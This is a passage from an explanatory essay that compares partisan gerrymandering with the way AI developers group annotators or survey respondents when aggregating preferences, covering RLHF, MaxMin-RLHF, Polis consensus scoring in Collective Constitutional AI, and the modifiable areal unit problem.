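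The main evidence comes from simulations with real election results and geography in every state that draws congressional districts. The procedure greatly reduced partisan bias, and its maps did at least as well as those of independent commissions and special masters. But the simulations assume that the parties can predict the votes and want only to win seats. The search method also may not find either party's best move.

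### Protecting the popular-vote winner

Bierbrauer and Polborn (2024), in *Competitive Fair Redistricting*, focus on preventing reversals. Under their procedure, each party receives half of the state's precincts, with the same mix of Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning ones. The state has an even number of districts, plus one seat elected statewide. The first party fills half of every district with its precincts, and the second party fills the other half.

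In the simplest example, half of the precincts lean each way, and a party that drew the map alone could guarantee itself nine of twelve districts. When the parties share the drawing, the second party can balance every district so that each goes to the winner of the popular vote. If the first party's half of a district is 60 percent Democratic-leaning, for instance, the second can make its own half 60 percent Republican-leaning. The first party can protect itself by putting all its friendly precincts in half of the districts. Whenever it wins the popular vote, it then wins those districts and the statewide seat, whatever precincts the second party adds.

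Which party goes first matters when one party's supporters are more concentrated. In another example, a third of the precincts are strongly Democratic and the rest lean slightly Republican. If Republicans go first, Democrats can win most of the seats even when Republicans have almost 55 percent of the vote. Bierbrauer and Polborn prove that in a version with many rounds, each party has a strategy that wins it a majority of seats whenever it wins the popular vote, regardless of who starts.

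The proof ignores geography, and Bierbrauer and Polborn describe it as a theoretical limit on what a well-designed process could achieve, not a plan ready for use. They also don't predict that parties would use the protective strategy, since a party might prefer safe seats for its leaders.

All of these protocols would require a party that controls redistricting to give up some of that control. Palmer and colleagues suggest that a state court could order the parties to use the define-and-combine procedure when it needs a replacement map. The judges would then not have to choose a measure of fairness, but the court would have to be willing to intervene. A legislature that adopted a protocol by ordinary law could repeal it when the majority no longer liked the results.

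### Districts with several seats

In larger districts with proportional seats, a party that gets 45 percent of a district's vote wins some of its seats instead of none, so cracking and packing have less effect. Under the D'Hondt method, a common way to allocate such seats, one of two parties wins j of a district's M seats if it has more than j/(M + 1) of the vote there. Each seat therefore costs 1/(M + 1) of a district's votes, and a party with a share b of the total vote can win at most about

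b × (M + 1)/M

of all seats. With one seat per district, this is the earlier limit of 2b. With five, it is only 1.2b. For a parliament of 15 seats, the smallest vote share that can win a majority changes as follows.

| Arrangement of 15 seats | Share of the vote that a party must exceed to win 8 seats |
| --- | --- |
| 15 districts with 1 seat | 26.7% |
| 5 districts with 3 seats | 40.0% |
| 3 districts with 5 seats | 44.4% |
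| 1 district with 15 seats | 50.0% |

A reversal is still possible with five-seat districts. A party with 51, 51 and 34 percent of the vote in three such districts wins three, three and two seats. That gives it a majority of the 15 seats with just over 45 percent of the total vote.

A mapmaker can also help a party by varying the number of seats per district, drawing three-seat districts where the party is slightly ahead and four-seat districts where it is slightly behind. A party with 55 percent of the vote wins two of three seats in a three-seat district but only two of four in a four-seat district.

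Only a single statewide district, or a rule that allocates seats by the pooled total, removes the effect of boundaries on the parties' seats. Tucker-Foltz mentions one such rule, Fair Majority Voting, which keeps single-member districts but gives each party its share of the seats statewide, so in some districts the candidate with fewer votes wins.

Bierbrauer and Polborn point to other drawbacks of proportional systems, such as difficult coalition talks. Switching to such a system would also need approval from the people who won under the old rules. For the US House, Congress would have to change the federal law that requires single-member districts.

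### Judging maps by seats alone

A legislature could instead write a rule that tells any mapmaker which maps are acceptable. The simplest kind would look only at how many seats each party wins. Puppe and Tasnádi, in *Axiomatic districting*, consider five conditions for such a rule in a state with two parties, equal districts and known votes:

- In a state with two districts, all acceptable maps give the parties the same numbers of seats.
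- If the same seat results are possible in two such states, the rule chooses the same result in both.
- If a map is acceptable, so is every other map with the same seat totals.
- If a map is acceptable for the whole state, any group of its districts is an acceptable map for the area they cover.
- Exchanging the two parties' supporters does not change which maps are acceptable.

They prove that no rule can meet all five conditions whenever a mapmaker can get from any permitted map to any other by redrawing two districts at a time. The only rules that meet the first four are those that always give one particular party as many seats as possible. These perfect gerrymanders fail the fifth condition because they favour a party by name.

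In a two-district state, the first three conditions allow only rules that always favour the same party, always prefer an even split or always prefer a clean sweep. Puppe and Tasnádi show that the last two kinds cannot be extended to larger states without violating the fourth condition.

Proportionality fails the fourth condition too. In one of their examples, 11 A voters and 16 B voters live in a state with three districts, so the most proportional result gives A one seat. In one map with this result, B wins two neighbouring districts. But if those two districts were a separate state, the same rule would not allow B to win both, because redrawing the line between them could give each party one seat.

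The fourth condition is the easiest to doubt. Puppe and Tasnádi defend it by noting that many federal countries use the same districts for local and national elections, so a map should be fair in each region. But someone who cares mainly about who controls the national parliament could accept a lopsided result in one region if another region offsets it. Puppe and Tasnádi also admit that the second condition is strong, since it makes the rule treat a party with 70 percent of the vote the same as one with 55 percent if the same seat results are possible.

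A legislature that keeps the fourth condition and wants to treat the parties equally must therefore base its rule on more than seat totals. It could add criteria such as vote margins or town boundaries, but the majority that writes the rule could then choose the criteria that help its own side.

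## Where do groups enter the aggregation of values for AI systems?

Legislatures need districts because each district elects somebody, but developers can train an AI system on people's judgements without dividing those people into groups. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses no groups. It starts with a language model that can already answer questions. Annotators compare two of its answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a *reward model*, a program that scores answers, so that the answers annotators picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Finally, developers adjust the language model so that it gives high-scoring answers more often, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

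The scores usually follow the Bradley–Terry formula, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain. If r(y) is the score of answer y, the probability that an annotator picks y over y′ is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

A lead of one point therefore means a 73 percent chance. Developers look for the scores that make all the recorded choices most likely. Each comparison adds one term to this calculation, whoever made it, so standard training pools the judgements, and no partition of the annotators can affect it. (It pools comparisons, not people, so an annotator who judges 500 pairs counts ten times as much as one who judges 50.)

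Whoever chooses the answers that annotators compare can still affect the result. With enough comparisons and no restriction on the scores, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda scores, which measure how often annotators prefer an answer to another one drawn at random. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer answer A to answer B. Then someone adds a copy of B that everyone ranks just below B. If all 100 annotators compare every pair, B gets 40 votes against A and 100 against its copy, for a total of 140. A gets 60 against each, for a total of 120. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Halpern and colleagues consider this a natural problem for language models, which tend to produce many versions of the same answer.

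They also note that many developers reduce each comparison to the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This discards the size of each majority, as a two-tier election does, but the units are pairs of answers rather than groups of people.

Pooling can serve minorities badly. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators with different preferences, and fitted one reward model to all their choices. When the groups were the same size, the model predicted 67 percent of one group's choices and 70 percent of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 percent of the majority's choices but only 42 percent of the minority's, which is worse than chance. They also prove that a single reward model must fall short for a group whose preferences are distinctive enough, and that the lower bound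 on this shortfall rises as the group's share of the annotators falls.

A good match with the pooled total can hide such failures. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example in which two groups of equal size support an option by 80 percent and 20 percent. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second is off by 60 points for each group, yet it still gives the correct overall figure of 50 percent.

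One response is to use a *group-wise objective*, a training or selection target computed from each group's results instead of from all respondents pooled. The groups can be clusters of annotators, clusters of people who vote alike on written principles, or countries.

### Reward models for clusters of annotators

Chakraborty and colleagues fit a separate reward model to each cluster of annotators. They choose the number of clusters in advance and start with one reward model for each. A program assigns each annotator to the cluster whose reward model makes that person's choices most likely, then refits each model to its members' choices, and repeats both steps until the results settle. The researchers therefore set the number of groups, and the annotators' choices determine who belongs to each one.

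In a test with 60 simulated annotators, 30 of each type, the program had sorted everyone correctly after four rounds. The test was easy because there were two types and the researchers had asked for two clusters. Real annotators can differ in many ways at once, and there may be no correct number of clusters.

Once the reward models are ready, the method trains the language model to maximise the average score of the worst-off group. At each step, it finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the language model to raise that score. On one dataset, GPT-4, as judge, preferred the resulting model's answers to the original model's 57.5 percent of the time by the majority group's standards and 60 percent by the minority's. With a single reward model and a ten-to-one majority, the figures were 55 and 45 percent. The minority therefore gained 15 percentage points and the majority lost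 nothing, but the test used only 50 prompts, and both the annotators and the judge were simulated.

Comparing the groups' scores requires a common scale, which the annotators' choices do not supply. The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so adding five points to every score in one cluster's reward model would fit that cluster's choices equally well. But it could change which cluster is worst-off, so someone has to choose the zero point for each cluster's scores. This kind of training is also unstable and computationally demanding, according to *MPO* (2025), which proposes a way to combine preferences that takes less computation.

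A clustering program also computes its groups from people's answers, whereas a mapmaker can redraw electoral districts without changing any votes. Once the program's settings are fixed, the answers alone determine who is in which group. The people who choose the settings, especially the number of clusters, and the people who write the questions therefore hold the power over boundaries that a mapmaker holds over districts.

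### Opinion groups in Polis

Polis is an open-source platform for large online discussions. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) presents it as a way to scale up deliberation. Participants submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on each other's. The program puts all the votes in a table and reduces it to a flat map (*Opportunities and Risks of LLMs for Scalable Deliberation with Polis*, 2023) using principal component analysis, which finds the two directions along which people's votes differ most. People who vote alike end up close together on the map.

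A method called k-means then divides the map into k groups. It places k centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats these steps until the groups stop changing. The method cannot choose k itself. According to The Computational Democracy Project, which maintains Polis, the program picks the number of groups with the *silhouette coefficient*. For one participant this is

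(b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other members of the same group and b is the average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The average over all participants is close to 1 when the groups are tight and far apart. The usual settings allow between two and five groups and leave out people who have cast fewer than seven votes.

Polis sorts participants into opinion groups automatically, and the people running a discussion don't need to choose how many groups there are. But the designers of Polis chose the method and its limits. The Computational Democracy Project says that this method, k-means, is predictable and easy to interpret but can find only a narrow range of patterns. A minority that votes differently on many statements is likely to form its own group, but one that differs on only one or two, however strongly, may be scattered across the other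 groups because those statements have little influence on the map.

The groups matter because Polis uses them to look for common ground. Its measure of *group-aware consensus* multiplies the estimated shares of each group that agree with a statement:

score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees) × …

The product is low if even one group mostly disagrees, whatever that group's size. This is meant to protect minorities, but it also makes the score depend on how people are divided into groups. Suppose 90 of 100 people agree with a statement and 10 do not.

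| Groups | Where the ten dissenters are | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One group of 100 | All together | 0.90 |
| 80 and 20 | All in the larger group | 0.875 |
| 80 and 20 | Eight in the larger, two in the smaller | 0.81 |
| Five groups of 20 | Two in each | 0.59 |
| 80 and 20 | All in the smaller group | 0.50 |

With a fixed pass mark, more groups make it harder for any statement to pass. If organisers instead accept a fixed number of the highest-scoring statements, the number of groups matters only when it changes their ranking.

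### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by Constitutional AI, in which a program judges answers against a list of written principles called the *constitution*. Anthropic's employees had compiled the existing constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's account of the experiment, acknowledges that this gives developers an outsized role in choosing the model's values.

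For *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and geography, except that all of them had read about or discussed generative AI. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the discussion. Participants contributed 1,127 more and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34, which appears to be the number of votes per contributed statement.) After the organisers removed duplicates, nonsense and statements they considered irrelevant or offensive, 275 statements remained. The typical participant had therefore voted on only a small fraction of them, so the program had to place people on the map using incomplete information.

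Polis found two opinion groups. The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus and took them from the top until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number they had counted in Anthropic's existing constitution. They wanted the two lists to be similar in length so that the training would work equally well on both. The cutoff, a score of about 0.723, therefore depended on the number of ideas in Anthropic's own document as well as on the votes.

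Strong support in one group can make up for weaker support in the other, so Anthropic's description of the accepted statements as those that passed a threshold of consensus within both groups is not quite accurate. A statement with 100 percent support in one group and 73 percent in the other would pass, while one with 84 percent in both would score 0.71 and fail.

Group size does not affect the score either. Suppose one group had 900 members and the other 100. A statement with 99 percent support in the large group and 70 percent in the small one would score 0.69 and fail, although 96 percent of all participants agreed with it. A statement with 86 percent support in each group would score 0.74 and pass.

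Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements they excluded because the groups disagreed. One was that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences or rights, and the other was that it should put personal responsibility and individual liberty before collective welfare. The researchers had written both statements themselves, as part of the initial 21. Other statements, such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should be an ordained minister", failed because few people in either group supported them, so a pooled vote would have rejected them too.

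Most statements were not very divisive. For the median statement, the shares of "agree" and "disagree" votes differed by 75 percentage points, so drawing the groups differently would probably have left most of the scores in roughly the same order. But the median score was 0.70, just below the cut-off, so small changes in score could have decided whether a statement near the middle got in. The researchers published the data, so anyone can recalculate the scores with three groups, or with none.

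After the vote, the researchers merged similar statements into 75 principles and trained two models that were identical except for their constitutions. About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. The two models performed equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the one trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. Both models reflected liberal opinions better than conservative ones, and the public constitution did not measurably change that balance.

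The researchers could not directly measure how closely either model followed its constitution, so it is hard to say how much difference adding or removing one principle would make. Some of their examples suggest that a single principle can matter. The public constitution includes a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". The model trained on that constitution declined a request for a very scary story about death, while the other model wrote the story.

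### Countries as units

Researchers can also use groups that exist before anyone answers a question. Wu and Bodhwani classify studies by the people whose views a model is supposed to reflect. Of the 38 cases they count in 29 papers, 17 use countries or regions, 14 use social or demographic subgroups and 7 use a whole population.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country in an international opinion survey as one group. The survey has 2,554 multiple-choice questions and records what share of each country's respondents chose each option. For every question, the language model being trained predicts how a typical group would answer. A small program for each country, trained on that country's data, scores how well the prediction fits the country's answers. A central server receives only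 these scores and combines them into the number used to train the model.

A respondent's answers don't affect which country they belong to, so the partition is independent of the opinions, as in an ordinary election. The borders come from governments and history. But the researchers choose to group people by country, when their method would also allow grouping by age or political leaning, and the survey's organisers decide which countries to include.

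Srewa and colleagues compare several ways to combine the scores. The simplest is the average over countries, with the same weight for each. The formula has no term for population, so a country of one million people counts as much as a country of one billion. Other options are the lowest score, which protects the country the model fits worst, and the highest. All three are special cases of

(1/α) × log( (e^(αr₁) + … + e^(αr_N)) / N ),

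where r₁ to r_N are the countries' scores. The result approaches the average as α approaches zero, the highest score as α becomes very large, and the lowest as it becomes very negative.

They also propose an adaptive version. It uses the plain average as long as the standard deviation of the countries' scores is no more than roughly a third of their mean. When the scores differ more, it gives a larger coefficient to countries that the model has served badly in the past. A country whose past score is 0.1 lower than another's gets a coefficient about 2.7 times as large. In their tests, this version reached a fairness index of about 0.99 out of 1 on two of the scoring methods. But the index measures only how evenly the model serves the countries as units, so it would not reveal a minority that the model serves badly in every country.

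The choice of units can also change which answer wins. Suppose three countries score answer P at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and all three score answer Q at 0.65. P has the higher average, 0.7. If the researchers instead treat the first two countries as a single region, which also scores P at 0.9 and Q at 0.65, the average for P falls to 0.6 and Q wins. Merging the two countries doesn't change the lowest or the highest score, because they had identical scores.

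### Three regroupings of the same answers

The effect of the groups is easiest to see when everyone's answers stay the same and only the partition changes.

Suppose 40 of 100 respondents support a proposed principle, and the respondents are divided into five groups of 20. If each group casts one vote by majority, the principle needs at least 11 supporters in each of three groups, or 33 in all. The 40 supporters can win three groups to two if enough of them are concentrated in three groups, but they lose all five if there are eight in each. This is the same packing and cracking that occurs in electoral districting, with clusters of respondents in place of districts.

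Averaging the groups' levels of support avoids the loss of margins but not the effect of unequal sizes. Suppose 20 of the 40 supporters form one group, and the other 80 people, including the remaining 20 supporters, form a second. Support is 100 percent in the first group and 25 percent in the second. The equal-weight average is

(100 + 25) / 2 = 62.5 percent,

although only 40 percent of all respondents support the principle. Each person in the small group has four times as much influence as each person in the large one. If the small group instead consists of 20 opponents, the average is (0 + 50) / 2 = 25 percent. Weighting each group by its number of members gives 40 percent in both cases.

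More groups allow a larger distortion. If each of the 40 supporters is a group of one and the 60 opponents form a single group, 40 of the 41 groups have 100 percent support, and the average across groups is almost 98 percent.

Maximising the result of the worst-off group has a different weakness. Suppose 80 people value policy X at 1 and policy Y at 0.6, while the other 20 value X at 0 and Y at 0.5.

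| Groups | Lowest group average for X | Lowest group average for Y | Winner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The 80 and the 20 | 0 | 0.5 | Y |
| The 20 spread evenly over all groups | 0.8 | 0.58 | X |

When the 20 form their own group, X leaves that group with nothing, so Y wins. If they instead make up a fifth of every group, their low scores under X are averaged with the majority's high ones, and X wins. Y can also win without the 20 having a group to themselves. If s is their share of the group where they are most concentrated, the lowest group average is 1 − s for X and 0.6 − 0.1s for Y. Y therefore wins whenever s is more than 4/9, which takes only nine of them in a group of 20.

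This reverses the usual effect of packing. Under this objective, a concentrated minority gains something close to a veto, and a mapmaker who wants to silence it has to crack it. Clustering people by similarity therefore tends to strengthen minorities that differ from everyone else in many ways, because it puts their members in the same group.

Chakraborty and colleagues base their objective on the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, which maximises the welfare of the worst-off individual. Applied to individuals, that rule does not depend on grouping. The worst-off person gets 0 under X and 0.5 under Y, so Y wins under every partition. The partition matters when researchers replace individuals with group averages.

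### Group sizes and group composition

Some objectives depend on the partition only when the groups differ in size, while others depend on who is in each group even when the groups are equally large.

| Objective | Can swapping members change it if all groups are the same size? | Can regrouping change it if sizes differ? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled average | No | No |
| Group averages weighted by size | No | No |
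| Group averages with equal weight | No | Yes |
| One vote per group | Yes | Yes |
| Lowest group average | Yes | Yes |
| Product of the groups' support | Yes | Yes |

When groups are equal in size, the boundaries between them don't change an equal-weight average, because every person has the same weight. The last three objectives still depend on how opinions are distributed over the groups, even if the groups are equal in size or weighted by size. By Mori's theorem, having each group report a full ranking of the options would not generally be enough to remove this dependence either.

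Developers can also avoid groups by letting models of individual people vote. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) builds a small reward model for each annotator by mixing a few shared components in different proportions. Some of these models form a jury, rank the language model's candidate answers and choose one by a voting rule. Because each juror represents one person, there are no group boundaries to redraw. If each juror represented a cluster instead, and the answer with the most votes won, a minority of annotators could win, as the 40 respondents do.

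Freedman finds that the jury's composition and the voting rule can still substantially change the result. Her jury includes simulated annotators from different centuries, with an equal number of seats for each period, so the way people are grouped again affects the aggregation. On a jury with three periods, splitting one period in two would raise its combined share of the seats from a third to a half.

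## How serious is the worry about AI, and what would limit it?

The worry is that a developer could steer an AI system's values by deciding how to group the people it consults. The argument has three premises:

1. The result depends on the grouping.
2. Someone chooses the grouping.
3. That person can foresee its effect.

If all three are true, that person can pick the grouping that gives the result they want, as a mapmaker who favours B can in the nine-voter example. This shows that steering is possible, but not that anyone does it or that it is the easiest way to influence a model.

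The first premise is true of some objectives, such as one vote per group or the lowest group average, but not of a pooled average. Even where it is true, the options usually have to be fairly close, like the statements near the cut-off in Anthropic's experiment with Polis.

The second premise holds even when a program forms the groups, because someone still sets the number of clusters and writes the questions. It is weaker for groups such as countries, because a developer who decides to use them does not set their borders.

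Whether the third premise holds depends mostly on timing. A developer who already has the answers can calculate the result under any grouping, but one who has to choose the groups first must guess, although earlier surveys can make the guess a good one. The finished model's behaviour is harder to predict, and a developer might get a principle accepted but see little change in how the model behaves.

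A team can also bias the outcome unintentionally. If it tries several groupings and keeps the one whose results look most sensible, it may favour its own views.

### Reruns of the same answers

The most direct test would be to take one set of preference data, group the respondents in several ways and compare the results. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that does this, which is only weak evidence that none exists. Researchers could use PRISM, a dataset mentioned in *Hidden Consensus* (2026), and group its 1,500 participants from 75 countries by country, continent or similarity of opinion. None of the studies discussed here documents a developer choosing groups to get a preferred result, but none set out to look for this.

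The closest experiment changes which annotators count instead of how they are grouped. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) used a dataset in which annotators rated prompts for harm from 0 to 100. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority's view of whether the prompt was harmful, with 50 as the dividing line. The majority's view changed for 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half of the annotators, and for 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. The most consistent annotators also tended to give higher harm ratings, so a developer who dropped the others as unreliable would also adopt a stricter standard of harm.

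In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) trained one method twice on the same coffee ratings, first with everyone in a single group and then with six overlapping groups. The worst-served group did better with six. The researchers did not try other sets of groups, so their results do not show how much the choice of groups matters.

### The modifiable areal unit problem

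Geographers have much more experience with regrouping. The same data can give different results when they divide the map differently, which they call the *modifiable areal unit problem*. Wong (2004), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem (MAUP)*, traces the first observations to 1934 and the name to a 1979 study by Openshaw and Taylor. He distinguishes between the *zoning effect*, which comes from moving boundaries while the number of units stays about the same, and the *scale effect*, which comes from using larger or smaller units.

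Openshaw and Taylor compared two figures for each of Iowa's 99 counties, the Republican share of the 1968 presidential vote and the share of older residents. The correlation between the two across the counties was 0.35. They then merged the counties into larger zones in thousands of random ways and recalculated the correlation each time. The correlation varied widely even though the underlying figures stayed the same.

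A 2026 replication used slightly different data and began with a county-level correlation of 0.22. A thousand ways of merging the counties into six connected zones gave correlations from −0.36 to 0.99. An analyst could therefore have reported a strong tendency for places with more older residents to be Republican, or a weaker tendency in the opposite direction. With 48 zones, the range narrowed to 0.04 to 0.50. Allowing zones made of disconnected pieces lowered the six-zone minimum to −0.59 but hardly changed the maximum.

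The typical size of the shift is less certain than the range. *The Effect of Aggregation on Bivariate Statistics* describes Openshaw and Taylor's correlations as peaking at or near the original value, but in the replication the average correlation for six connected zones was 0.59. Different methods may explain part of the difference, since Openshaw and Taylor averaged the counties' percentages, while the replication added up the people and votes.

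Lee, Rogers and Soifer (2025), in *The Modifiable Areal Unit Problem in Political Science*, found the same problem in recent election data. They measured the correlation between population density and the 2020 Democratic vote within each state, using units such as towns, counties and congressional districts. Its strength changed with the unit. For congressional districts, it ranged from almost −1 in Idaho to almost 1 in Minnesota and Louisiana, though the Idaho figure means little because the state has only two districts and a straight line always fits two points. In one of their simulations, a variable had a negative effect at single locations but a positive one under most groupings.

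These experiments show that regrouping can have a large effect, but they do not measure how far a developer could steer a model. They concern relationships between two variables, whereas developers mostly combine levels of support, and regrouping does not change an average that weights every unit by its population. The closest parallel is Wong's table for Washington, D.C., where 69 percent of residents were non-white. Averaging the local percentages without weighting by population gave 72 percent for census tracts and 56 percent for ZIP codes. A developer who gives every country equal weight, whatever its population, introduces the same kind of error.

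### Developers and mapmakers

A developer has more freedom than a mapmaker, because districts have to follow where people live, but a developer can put any respondents together in groups of any size.

A developer may also know the answers before forming the groups, while a mapmaker has to predict how people will vote and can lose narrow leads if opinion shifts. The collected answers cannot shift, so a group that supports a principle by a margin of one respondent is as useful to the developer as a unanimous one. The developer can also keep the answers and groups private and try hundreds of groupings before announcing one, whereas electoral maps are public and opponents can challenge them in court.

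The worry does not apply to much of AI training, which pools people's judgements without dividing them into groups. Where groups do exist, anyone who has the data can easily check their effect by regrouping the answers and recomputing the result, because a respondent's answers do not depend on which group a developer later puts them in. Testing a different electoral map is harder, because analysts have to guess how new candidates and districts would have changed people's votes.

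Developers also have more direct ways to influence the result. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists several, including selecting annotators who agree with the designers, training them with worked examples and overruling them when they deviate. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers wrote the opening statements and set the cut-off. A company can also write a constitution without consulting anyone. Halpern and colleagues point out that even when the public writes the constitution, someone still has to decide what to do when its principles conflict.

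Regrouping is therefore most useful to a developer who wants to say that the public chose the model's values. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes annotators who stand in for the designers from annotators who have their own authority as representatives of the public. Designers gain little from steering annotators who only stand in for them, because the designers are already openly in charge. Steering the public's representatives, however, undermines the reason for asking them. The worry is most serious for projects that treat annotators as representatives of the public and also use an objective sensitive to grouping. In ordinary pooled training, the choice of questions and annotators matters more than the grouping.

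### What pooling leaves out

Developers could stop the choice of group boundaries from affecting the outcome by pooling everyone's answers, but minorities could be worse off, as the smaller group was in Chakraborty and colleagues' simulation.

*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports a related problem in HateXplain, a dataset of online posts, each labeled by three annotators. Annotators often disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, and models trained only on the majority label became overconfident about these posts. The researchers suspect that reward models have the same problem but did not test any. They also acknowledge that, with three annotators, a two-to-one split may just mean that someone misread the post.

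The coffee study gives more direct evidence about groups. Brodkey and colleagues tested two methods that learn one mix of coffees for everyone. Both raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than if each person had received a coffee at random.

Defenders of groups have to accept the first premise, because a group can protect a minority only if the grouping can change the result. The protection also depends on where the boundaries are drawn. In the earlier example with policies X and Y, the 20 people whom X would leave with nothing are safe if they form their own group, but they lose if the developer spreads them evenly across the groups. So the case for protecting minorities supports drawing groups around minorities that there is reason to protect, but not letting the developer group people however it likes.

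### Choosing the groups first

A developer can weaken the third premise by fixing the groups before anyone answers, so that it can't try different groupings until one gives the result it wants. Clusters can't be fixed this way because their members depend on the answers, but the developer can commit in advance to the clustering program and its settings, including the number of clusters and the minimum number of votes per person.

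Committing to the groups in advance is a weaker safeguard if the developer can predict the answers. If surveys already show how young and old people differ on a question, a developer who chooses age groups in advance knows roughly how those groups will affect the outcome.

What the developer has seen before committing also matters. Brodkey and colleagues fixed their coffee groups before the training runs they report, but they chose the groups by judgement after examining 375 respondents set aside for this purpose. They disclose that they had also explored the full dataset earlier, and they call the study exploratory for that reason. They had no obvious reason to favour a particular coffee, but a developer with a stake in the result could follow the same steps.

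Lee and colleagues think researchers should above all explain why their units suit the question. A developer would have to explain, for example, why countries are the right groups for deciding how a chatbot should discuss religion. The explanation is more convincing if it is written before the answers come in, because it is easy to find a respectable reason for almost any grouping afterwards.

### Publishing and rerunning

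Publishing the pooled result next to the grouped one shows where the groups made a difference. In the Polis example, a statement supported by 86 percent of participants passed, while one supported by 96 percent did not. Readers who saw both figures could ask whether protecting the smaller group was worth it, but the comparison alone would not answer that, since the gap may reflect either manipulation or the protection that the groups were meant to give a minority. If privacy prevents the release of individual answers, outsiders can still calculate the pooled result from each group's totals and head count, but they cannot test other groupings.

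Outsiders who have the individual answers can rerun the calculation under many partitions, much as researchers compare an electoral map with an ensemble. Wong reports a similar proposal in geography, to repeat the analysis with several sets of units and publish the range of results. Suppose 90 of 100 people agree with a statement and the pass mark is 0.723, the mark used in Anthropic's experiment. Of the five groupings in the earlier table, three give a score above the mark and two give one below it. Reporting that the statement passes under three of the five groupings gives readers more information than reporting only that it passes.

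A single alternative grouping is a poor test, as Lee and colleagues argue for maps. In the nine-voter example, 60 partitions elect B, so someone who deliberately chose one of them could present any of the other 59 as a successful check.

Deciding which partitions belong in the comparison is harder. Electoral maps have to follow legal rules about population, contiguity and so on. Developers have no such list of rules, and random groups would be misleading. Large random groups all resemble the whole population, so a grouping that followed a real minority would be an outlier even if the developer had chosen it honestly. A better comparison would vary the settings that a reasonable person might have chosen differently, such as the number of clusters, the clustering method or whether to group by age or region. Somebody still has to list those settings, and critics should be able to add to the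 list.

### Fairness gerrymandering

Even when the groups are fixed in advance, a classifier (a program that sorts people into categories such as "accept" and "reject") can treat every named group equally and still treat combinations of those groups very unequally. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) call this *fairness gerrymandering* in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, the population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women.

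| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black | All accepted | All rejected |
| White | All rejected | All accepted |

This classifier accepts half of the men, half of the women, half of the black people and half of the white people. Checking race and gender separately would reveal no difference, although the classifier rejects every black woman and every white man. In an electoral gerrymander, the mapmaker moves boundaries around the voters, but here the boundaries stay fixed and the unequal treatment occurs inside them. Similarly, a language model could serve men and women equally well, and old and young people equally well, while failing older women and younger men.

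Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a 2019 follow-up found that such violations were common even with methods designed to make classifiers fair.

They would require equal treatment for a very large family of subgroups, such as all combinations of certain attributes. The family cannot include every possible subgroup, because any classifier that makes mistakes is unfair to the set of people it gets wrong. Even a limited family can contain too many subgroups to check one by one. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is as hard as finding a simple rule that fits noisy data, a well-known machine learning problem that no fast method always solves.

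Ordinary learning methods often do well on such problems in practice, so the search can run as a game between two programs. An "auditor" looks for the worst-treated subgroup, a "learner" adjusts the classifier, and the two repeat these steps. On one dataset, this roughly equalised the false-alarm rate across a large family of groups defined by 18 attributes.

### Guarantees for overlapping groups

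Brodkey and colleagues extend this approach to preferences. Their method covers any list of groups a developer names before training, as long as the system can tell which groups a user belongs to, for example from saved instructions or settings. The groups may overlap, so the same user can belong to groups for women, older people and older women.

The method keeps a separate mix of answers for each group. When a user arrives, it blends the mixes of all the groups they belong to, shows them two answers and records which one they prefer. It then adjusts the mix and the weight of each of those groups. The final system averages the blends from every round, so users with different group memberships can get different answers.

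The guarantee concerns *distortion*, which is the average satisfaction a group would get from its best single mix of answers, divided by the satisfaction it actually gets. A distortion of 1 means that the group does as well as it would with that mix, and 2 means that it gets half as much. With enough data, the method keeps every named group's distortion at or below

(β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1).

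Here β measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. The formula assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everyone and satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 1.

| β | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Upper limit on distortion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 |

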